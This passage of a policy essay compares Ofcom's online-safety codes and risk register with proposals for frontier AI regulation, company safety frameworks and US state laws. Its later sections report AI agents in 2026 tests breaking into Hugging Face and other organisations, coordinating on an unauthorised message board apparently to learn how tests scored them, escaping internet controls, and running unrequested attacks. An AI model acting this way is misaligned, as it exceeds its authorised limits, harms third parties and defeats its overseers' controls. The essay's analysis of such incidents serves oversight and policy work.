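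Larger companies and smaller rivals each thought the rules would favour the other. Snap argued that lighter duties would give small services a cost advantage, while Bernard expected growing competitors to bear the heaviest burden, since well-funded incumbents already followed many of the practices. The Mid Size Platform Group, a trade body, feared that vendors of safety technology would raise their prices once the code created demand. Ofcom replied that it had little evidence of this and that any shortage would be temporary. It may be right about hash-matching, because membership of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that maintains a hash database, starts at about £1,000 a year and includes the matching software.

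### When existing practice becomes the limit

A code based on existing practice may also require too little of the companies whose practice it was based on. Charities told Ofcom that the standards in its first package were too low, and a few providers said they were already taking steps that had no equivalent in its proposals. Others objected to calling what companies currently do "good practice" because they thought it often fell short. The 5Rights Foundation complained of a "fixation" on evidence from providers.

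Ofcom denied demanding too much evidence. It said that proof of a risk does not show which remedy will work, and that a bad remedy can harm people's rights, for example through surveillance. It had also included some measures on limited evidence where the reasoning was strong, and had drafted its proposals before it had the power to demand information from companies.

A regulator can most easily assess measures that companies have tried, and companies choose what to try partly based on how it affects their revenue. Ofcom revised its Register of Risks to explain that companies may lack a commercial incentive to build systems that minimise harm, because doing so may reduce revenue. Scanning for child abuse images costs money but barely affects what ordinary users see. Redesigning a recommender system could reduce the time people spend on the platform, so fewer companies are likely to have tried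 it and produced evidence that it works.

Basing a code on existing practice can also tie it to old technology. Ofcom first proposed that large services at risk of fraud should search posts for keywords linked to items used in fraud. It knew that better tools existed, such as machine learning, but had too little evidence of their cost and effectiveness to recommend them. It dropped the proposal after the consultation and began work on a more flexible measure. Google warned that companies would have a "perverse incentive" to avoid more accurate tools until Ofcom had approved them.

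The limit can move. Ofcom said it would raise its standards over time, and in November 2026 it decided to recommend technology for finding previously unidentified child abuse images, which goes beyond hash-matching. But that decision came almost two years after the first codes.

### Cost and frontier AI

Compliance costs matter much less for frontier AI. Ofcom's highest estimate for building a hash-matching system, £339,000, is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

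Cost would still matter if the rules reached universities, start-ups and people who adapt existing models, which thresholds are meant to prevent. The EU sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, California's law adds a revenue test, and the EU Code of Practice allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. Ofcom considered using revenue to decide which services are large but rejected it, partly because an unprofitable service can be well funded if investors expect it to make a profit later. An AI start-up could likewise raise enough money to train a frontier model before it has many customers. A revenue test could exempt that company when it has a dangerous model and little experience of safety work.

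A threshold based on computation has a different gap. A model trained on biological data with relatively little computation could be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general model, and removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model takes very little computation. An AI law could follow the example of Ofcom's hash-matching measure, which covers small file-sharing services as well as large platforms. It could cover every developer above a computation threshold, plus any developer whose model shows a specified dangerous capability in testing. The regulator would have to test smaller models itself or pay for the tests, because a start-up has little reason to look for a result that would bring it under the law.

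### Copying the leading developers

Writing the leading AI developers' current practices into law would be riskier than requiring hash-matching. Many companies had used hash-matching, independent charities had checked the databases, and police had records of the children protected. Frontier safety practices have had much less outside scrutiny. If no model has helped anyone make a biological weapon, that might be because the developer's filters work or because nobody capable has tried.

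The evidence would also come mainly from a few competing companies. Schuett and colleagues expect competition to make developers spend too little on safety, and if they are right, the companies' common practice will include that underspending. A developer could also promote a method it already uses but its rivals would find expensive. Leading companies might avoid trying a costly safeguard in case the regulator made it compulsory, although they might welcome a rule that made competitors pay for it too.

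Open-weight models make it harder to base rules for all developers on the leading companies' practices. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model if it is dangerous. Developers can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that other people run, so a code that required it of everyone would in effect ban open-weight release, perhaps without anyone having decided to ban it.

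Excusing developers from whatever they cannot do would create the opposite problem. Ofcom makes an exception for content that a provider cannot feasibly remove, which the campaign group Clean Up the Internet called a major loophole. Under a similar exception, an AI developer could avoid having to monitor misuse by publishing its model's weights. A better rule would require developers of both open-weight and closed models to show before release that the model would not give serious help with a biological weapon under the conditions in which people could use it. For an open-weight model, the tests would have to include versions with the safeguards removed.

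There is still a good case for codifying some of what the best developers do. A company can drop a commitment from its own safety framework, and a legal minimum would prevent that while bringing weaker competitors up to the same level. The minimum should not come with a safe harbour unless people outside the companies have evidence that the practice works. Where they have none, the regulator could compare the few developers each year and require any company that does less than the most careful one to justify the difference. The regulator would need access to confidential information and would have to watch for companies agreeing to do less.

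## Could a government body write an authoritative risk register for frontier AI?

Ofcom could not choose measures until it knew which harms happen online and what makes them more likely. Section 98 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires it to assess the risks that illegal content and criminals' use of online services pose to people in the UK. It published its findings in December 2024 as the Register of Risks, which is nearly 500 pages long. An AI regulator that followed the same design would need a similar document before it could write a code, but it would have to describe some dangers that had never occurred.

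### How Ofcom built its Register

The Act lists more than 130 priority offences. Ofcom grouped them into kinds of harm and wrote a chapter on each, plus chapters on a few lesser offences such as sending flashing images to people with epilepsy. Every chapter describes the offence, how people commit it online and what it does to victims, then sets out the evidence on which features of a service make the offence more likely.

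Ofcom drew on more than 1,000 sources, including its own surveys, academic papers, police information, charities' research and responses to its consultations. Police recorded more than 7,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2023/24, up 89% since the offence came into force in 2017/18. In one of Ofcom's surveys, 87% of adult internet users had come across a scam or fraud online, and a quarter of those had lost money.

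Ofcom staff checked each source's methods, the size and coverage of its sample, its ethics, its independence, and whether its conclusions followed from its findings. Where technology had changed faster than the research, they also used investigative journalism, videos and podcasts, which Ofcom admits may be less rigorous.

The Act requires Ofcom to consider a service's functions, users, business model and management. Ofcom added the type of service, its recommender systems and its "commercial profile", because companies with few staff or very fast growth often manage risk badly. Ofcom calls a feature a "risk factor" for a harm once evidence connects the two. Livestreaming is a risk factor for terrorism, for example, because attackers have broadcast their attacks and others have copied them. That doesn't make livestreaming harmful in general, and Ofcom also describes the benefits of the features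 it lists.

Ofcom staff judged how strong each connection was instead of using a formula, because the numbers for different harms were not comparable. They included only the strong connections in the Risk Profiles. Animal charities asked for animal cruelty to appear under many more features. Ofcom added it to livestreaming but rejected most of the other additions, arguing that a list full of weak connections would no longer help providers see which harms to worry about most.

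Ofcom sometimes kept a link that the available figures seemed to contradict. For example, the games industry's trade body objected to the link between gaming services and child sexual abuse, since these services account for a small share of the abuse reports companies make. Ofcom kept the link because grooming often goes unreported and games bring many children into contact with strangers.

In nearly every chapter, Ofcom was describing something that had already happened many times. Its evidence was thin for some offences, such as human trafficking and unlawful immigration, but nobody doubted that people commit them. This probably helps explain why the Register was much less controversial than the codes. Respondents proposed hundreds of changes, but none told Ofcom its overall method was wrong, and Meta, the NSPCC and the Metropolitan Police all praised the work.

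Ofcom must keep the Register up to date but has no fixed timetable. The review website Trustpilot asked Ofcom to change the Risk Profiles once a year, while Lloyds Banking Group wanted a review every six months. Ofcom replied in 2024 that it had not yet decided how often to update them.

The first big test came when cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm became priority offences in December 2025. Ofcom consulted in March and published a revised Register on 25 June 2026, according to its *Illegal Harms updates* (2026). The revision combined self-harm with suicide and made cyberflashing a separate kind of harm, bringing the total from 17 to 18. When the new Register came out, the matching changes to the codes still had to go through Parliament.

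Evidence can go out of date in as little as six months. The Online Safety Act Network pointed out that the draft chapter on cyberflashing cited a 2024 survey, although a 2026 survey had found that 45% of women aged 18 to 24 had experienced cyberflashing. It also called Ofcom's approach to generative AI incomplete.

### Which parts would work for frontier AI?

An AI regulator could check its sources in the same way. It could also link harms to features, though the features would differ. They might include whether a developer publishes a model's weights, whether the model can run code or control other software, and how long it can work without a person checking it.

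For some harms, the regulator could also collect the same kind of evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses records from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents up to the end of August 2026 and rates the evidence on criminal misuse as strong, with many incidents and rapid growth, particularly in fraud and cyberattacks. A chapter on AI-assisted fraud could therefore look much like Ofcom's chapter on fraud.

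The method does not work for the most serious harms. There are no police statistics or survey data on AI-assisted pandemics, because none has happened. If an AI regulator included only well-evidenced connections, as Ofcom does in its Risk Profiles, it might have to leave out the dangers that people most want it to address.

Ofcom has faced a mild version of this problem. In 2024 it noted reports that early chatbots had given out instructions for making explosives and dangerous chemicals. It left some of its chatbot examples out of the Register's detailed analysis because there was so little evidence, and promised to keep watching. In June 2026 it added research on AI chatbots to the chapter on suicide and self-harm. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when the harm comes as many separate incidents, because the regulator can learn from the early ones, but it is much less reasonable when the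 first incident could kill thousands of people.

A frontier AI register would also need to cover harms to society as a whole, such as a long power grid failure. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm to individuals, so Ofcom mentions damage to society only where it is relevant.

The regulator would have to rely on tests of what models can do, experiments with people who use them, expert judgement and near misses, rather than on crime figures. Near misses are becoming more common. METR reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

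### What an entry on biological weapons could contain

A useful entry on biological weapons would separately assess how much AI helps people find information, obtain materials and do the skilled laboratory work needed to make them, because a model might help a lot with one of these and hardly at all with another. It would also distinguish between trained scientists and beginners, since a model might help them in different ways.

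There is fairly clear evidence that language models can give novices useful information for dual-use biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were about four times as accurate. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better on their own than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

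Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

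Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through almost every stage of the work. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, although this difference could have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn a manual skill better by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

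The trial does not show that AI makes no difference, because too few people finished for it to detect even large effects reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of showing it. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

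The trial has other limits. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

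The trial also gives a reason to be careful with expert opinion. Before it began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the predicted advantage for AI did not appear. An entry could still include expert warnings, such as one from a group of experts in April 2026 that progress in tasks like designing pathogens was lowering the expertise needed for misuse. But it should keep them separate from measurements.

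Here is how the main part of an entry might look in late 2026:

| Question | Current answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | Nobody appears to have publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI | Weak, since governments may keep such cases secret |
| Does AI help novices answer technical questions? | Yes, it makes them about four times as accurate | Good, but only for work on a computer |
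| Does AI help novices in the laboratory? | Possibly a little: about 1.4 times the chance of success, within a range of 0.74 to 2.62 | Moderate for mid-2025 models, weak for newer ones |
| Does AI help trained scientists? | It speeds up some legitimate research | Weak as evidence about weapons |
| How bad could it be? | Very large numbers of deaths | Expert judgement and the history of natural pandemics |

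The entry should give the date of each answer, the models it is based on, and the result that would change it. For example, a trial of current models with several hundred people could raise or lower the laboratory rating.

It should also avoid combining the answers into a single probability, because none of this research measures how many people would try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 untrained people attempted to make a dangerous virus over ten years, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes would be 0.01. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, that would rise to 0.014, and if AI also encouraged ten times as many people to try, it would rise to 0.14. Even a precise estimate of how much AI helps in the laboratory could therefore leave the overall risk uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

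### The closest existing documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is probably the best starting point. Independent experts from many countries review the research on what AI can do and the risks it poses, and they are open about how uncertain that research is. The report explains, for example, that biological weapons are difficult to research because testing whether AI helps people make them could break national security law or an international treaty, so researchers usually study similar but harmless procedures. Much of the other evidence is classified. The report's main weakness as a register is that it is written for governments in general. It does not specify which features of a particular model should worry its developer, and no developer has a legal duty to consult it.

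The UK's National Risk Register already has official status. It is the public version of a classified assessment and scores emergencies such as floods, cyberattacks and pandemics by their likelihood and the impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This method can assess events that have not happened yet, which Ofcom's mostly cannot. But the government writes the register for emergency planners, and has treated AI mainly as a slow-moving, "chronic" risk without a score of its own. The register also contains little about how a particular kind of model could cause harm.

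The MIT AI Risk Repository has the widest coverage. Researchers collected well over 1,000 risks from dozens of earlier documents and sorted them by cause and subject. The repository is useful for checking whether a list has missed something. But a risk's inclusion means only that somebody has described it, not that it is likely. A risk that ten authors copied from each other can look better established than one found in a single careful experiment.

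In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in 2024. The companion lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. NIST leaves each company to judge how serious each risk is for itself, so it supplies a procedure and a list of topics rather than a continuing assessment of the evidence.

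The UK's AI Security Institute does the most relevant original research of any British public body. The government set it up within DSIT in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it tests the strongest models, often before release. But it works by agreement with developers, and no statute lets it demand access to a model or stop a release. Its published results cover only the subjects it has chosen to test and is able to publish on. Even so, it already has much of the technical staff and many of the relationships that a register would need.

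### Why the author should be a government body

A government body could use evidence that outside researchers cannot. Intelligence agencies may know whether terrorist groups have tried to use AI models and what stopped them. A public laboratory with legal advice and secure premises could also run more realistic experiments, within the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention.

It could also compare findings across developers. Each company knows a lot about its own models and much less about its competitors'. If three developers each saw one strange result in testing, each might dismiss it as a fluke, while an official who saw all three would investigate.

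The other main argument is independence. Developers might play down a risk to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make their products seem powerful. Even good outside research can depend on the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, was one of the two funders that advised on Hong and colleagues' trial. The funders had no control over the trial's design, and blind judging and advance registration make bias less likely, but a register should still record who funded the research.

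### Why an official register could go wrong

A government body would still depend on developers for much of its information. For online harms, Ofcom could compare companies' claims with its own surveys of users and with reports from police, victims and charities. But few people outside an AI company can see how a model behaves before release, or how often its filters stop someone asking about pathogens. If developers chose what to share, an official register could present their view as the government's.

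A public risk register for frontier AI would have to leave out some details, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone in a laboratory could itself be useful to a terrorist. Outsiders would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check. Ofcom published a detailed account of its evidence, and charities found gaps in it. Far fewer people could find and correct gaps in a register that kept its evidence secret.

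Ministers could also change what the register covers. When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. People can reasonably disagree about whether those subjects belong in work on AI safety, but a register cannot be authoritative if its list of dangers changes with the government.

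An official list may also seem more certain than it is. The 2017 National Risk Register rated an influenza pandemic as the largest disease threat and suggested that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. In 2024, the Covid-19 public inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The register had included the risk of a new disease, but it gave a specific worst case that turned out to be much too small, and planners relied on that figure.

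The last danger is that companies stop looking for risks that aren't on the list. Ofcom tells providers that its Risk Profiles are only one source they should use and do not settle how risky a service is, but many providers still overlooked obvious risks in their first assessments. With frontier AI, the first person to notice a new risk will often be an employee of the company that trained the model, so a list that discouraged developers from looking would remove the best source of warnings.

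### A register that admits what it doesn't know

Some of these objections apply only to a register that gives one official answer for each risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* avoids this by rating the evidence for a risk separately from its severity. A frontier AI register could do the same, using a short scale that distinguishes recorded harm, controlled experiments, tests on harmless substitutes, and expert argument alone. Biological weapons would then have a high rating for severity and a mixed one for evidence, and the low completion rates in one trial would be harder to mistake for proof of safety.

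A rating of strong evidence would justify specific duties to reduce a risk, while a rating of weak evidence could still justify a duty to test for a catastrophic one. Like Ofcom, the regulator would insist on strong evidence before prescribing a remedy, but it could seek information sooner. The ratings would need outside scrutiny, because companies would have a reason to argue for lower ones and campaigners for higher ones.

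An AI regulator could update its evidence much faster than its code, since Ofcom published its revised Register in June 2026 without waiting for Parliament. The regulator could review each entry every three months and mark a finding as out of date if the models it was based on were more than a year old. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial would already be marked under that rule. Providers who asked Ofcom for fewer updates were worried about the cost of repeating their assessments, which frontier AI developers could easily afford. The staff writing the entries would do most of the work, and quarterly reviews could become a formality if there were too few of them.

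To keep companies looking beyond the list, the law could require a developer to tell the regulator within days if it found a serious risk that the register did not cover. The regulator would then have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to add the risk or explain why not, and could warn other developers privately before publishing anything. Developers would be reluctant to report if reporting mainly brought them new obligations. The law should therefore penalise hiding a risk, and a prompt report should not count as evidence of a breach. Employees would need a way to report directly to the regulator, in case their managers decided a finding was not serious.

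The AI Security Institute is the obvious body to do the testing and draft the entries. It would need legal power to obtain information, or the register would depend on developers' willingness to cooperate. It would be safer to give the final say on ratings to a panel that ministers could not dismiss for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Its members could have security clearance, so that someone outside the institute could check the classified evidence, and they could publish their disagreements. The register could be authoritative about what people have tested, how well, and on which models, but nobody knows enough to make it authoritative about how likely a catastrophe is.

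## What happens when developers write their own safety rules?

Leading AI developers have written their own safety frameworks without waiting for an official register. Anthropic published the first, a policy on dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Each framework identifies risks and sets out safety measures, as Ofcom's Register and codes do together, but it covers only one company's models.

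### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if it can explain how AI could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be impossible with older tools, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. For each danger, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it promises to act.

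| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people |
| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Does this against many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
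| Self-improvement | Is worth a capable research assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human scientists, or speeds up progress about fivefold for several months |
| What OpenAI promises | Adequate safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Adequate safeguards during development too, and a halt until it has specified them |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels it set in advance. Specialists may then test the model in more depth. They use a version that hardly ever refuses requests, because a skilled attacker may get around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people often learn to get more out of a model after its release.

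Employees send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior OpenAI staff. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Executives can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may consult outsiders, but they have no vote.

### Declaring a model Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

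On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Worried that the model had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws and built working attacks on both. Two products are arguably not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use its judgement, and it chose the more cautious reading.

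OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, having concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient. In its test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because about one in 12 still got through, OpenAI uses other software to look for misuse, and at first it let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A separate system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these checks might also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

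It is less clear that OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The 2025 framework left the safeguards standard for Critical models to be written later, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) still described the update as planned, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one before it released Astra. It had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, then resumed that training on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and no outsider had the authority to decide whether this counted as a halt.

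Independent testing was also less reassuring about how Astra behaves. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results can be true. But someone who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra was much better behaved than Sol.

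### What companies do better than a regulator

Developers know their own models well. OpenAI's staff saw that a perfect score might be misleading, and they had the model and the skills to write a better test. If a regulator had written the original test into a code, it would have needed time to notice the problem and then to consult on a replacement.

Companies can also change their rules faster than a regulator can. On the day OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used software tools. Ofcom has needed well over a year for each set of measures.

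OpenAI can also match its safeguards to each model. It requires the strictest security for Astra and for specialised cyber models, and monitors training and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring every model would be wasteful, because it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being checked. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A regulator would have struggled to choose that time limit in 2025, but now that the procedure exists, an inspector could check whether OpenAI follows it.

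### Rules that a company can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this, since if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones end up with the best models. But it means Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, which is the reason outside rules are necessary. Anthropic did add regular risk reports and a published plan for its safety work.

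OpenAI left itself a narrower exception. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must say publicly that it is doing so, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must still protect people better than the rival does.

Companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic's framework set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, the area in which OpenAI later declared Astra Critical. The same model could therefore have triggered extra safeguards at one company and none at another.

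Outside reviewers have given the frameworks poor marks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated what level of AI ability would make them pause development. The criteria are demanding, and a careful company with a brief document would score badly. The *AI Safety Index* (summer 2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, also assessed what companies did in practice. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic.

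These gradings predate the 2026 revisions, but one criticism of OpenAI's 2025 framework fits what happened with Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the framework, approved of the kinds of safeguard OpenAI described but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

### Three states make frameworks compulsory

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to have a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same template, and DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar apart from the audit Illinois added.

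| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Closely similar | Closely similar |
| What they must publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of the audit |
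| Does the law set the content? | It lists topics but no thresholds or safeguards | The same approach | The same approach |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

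California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer sets its thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A developer could satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any. Developers that train equally large models but earn less than $500 million do not need a framework. They only have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

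The main advance is that a developer must comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not, or that makes materially misleading statements about its compliance. A developer may still change its framework, even to drop a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer can also leave the promise out of the binding document, and a rule that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to do so. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and presented it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework is the one that counts under California law. Its top cyber level is worded almost exactly like the Critical threshold, but it contains no commitment to halt development. Anthropic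 had also written a separate document for the California law in December 2025.

OpenAI's legal document is stricter in other respects. It counts risks above California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, instead of thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code of Practice names as a risk, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. Here lawmakers decided which risks OpenAI had to consider and let it choose the measures, and its list of risks got longer.

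Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance, and its law is the first in America to do so, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a short guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft. But auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

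### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

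OpenAI had not been monitoring every use of its models with tools. It had concentrated on employees' everyday use of its strongest models and on its largest training runs, which it considered riskiest. It thinks the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but they were not in place during the test. A developer tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so it often has to run the test before it knows how much protection the test needs.

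On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Malicious software that one of the models had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

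The companies then stopped a good deal of work:

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it was confident in extra safeguards |
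| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November |

Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that, on 20 September, got past controls on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that, in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

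### Did self-regulation fail?

Judging by the events of July, the frameworks failed. OpenAI had promised safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, before any large-scale internal use of a model at its High cyber level. Its agents still attacked a real company, which noticed before OpenAI did. The September escape reflects even worse on self-regulation, because it came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security requirements. The thresholds were also poorly suited to the problem, because they measure what a model can do, while the immediate cause of these incidents was that companies could not keep their models inside a test.

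The pauses, however, suggest that competition does not always override safety. No regulator ordered them, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It shelved a major release in the same week that Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon.

But companies whose models have just broken into other organisations also have legal and commercial reasons to stop. OpenAI decided how long each pause lasted and what would end it, and outsiders could not check whether it had met its own conditions. The episode shows that developers will sometimes respond strongly once a danger is public, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop early enough to prevent a break-in.

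The incidents might not have triggered a report under California's law. The law requires a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm, or when the theft of a model or loss of control over it causes death or injury. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody appears to have suffered physical injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Lawyers could argue for months over whether the agents' unauthorised message board counted as that kind of deception. A rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's systems would be much easier to apply.

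OpenAI has since changed its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, announced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, around the start of December it also asked the leading developers to agree on shared thresholds, partly so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially. Both this request and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge imply that one company's framework cannot solve a problem that depends on what its competitors do.

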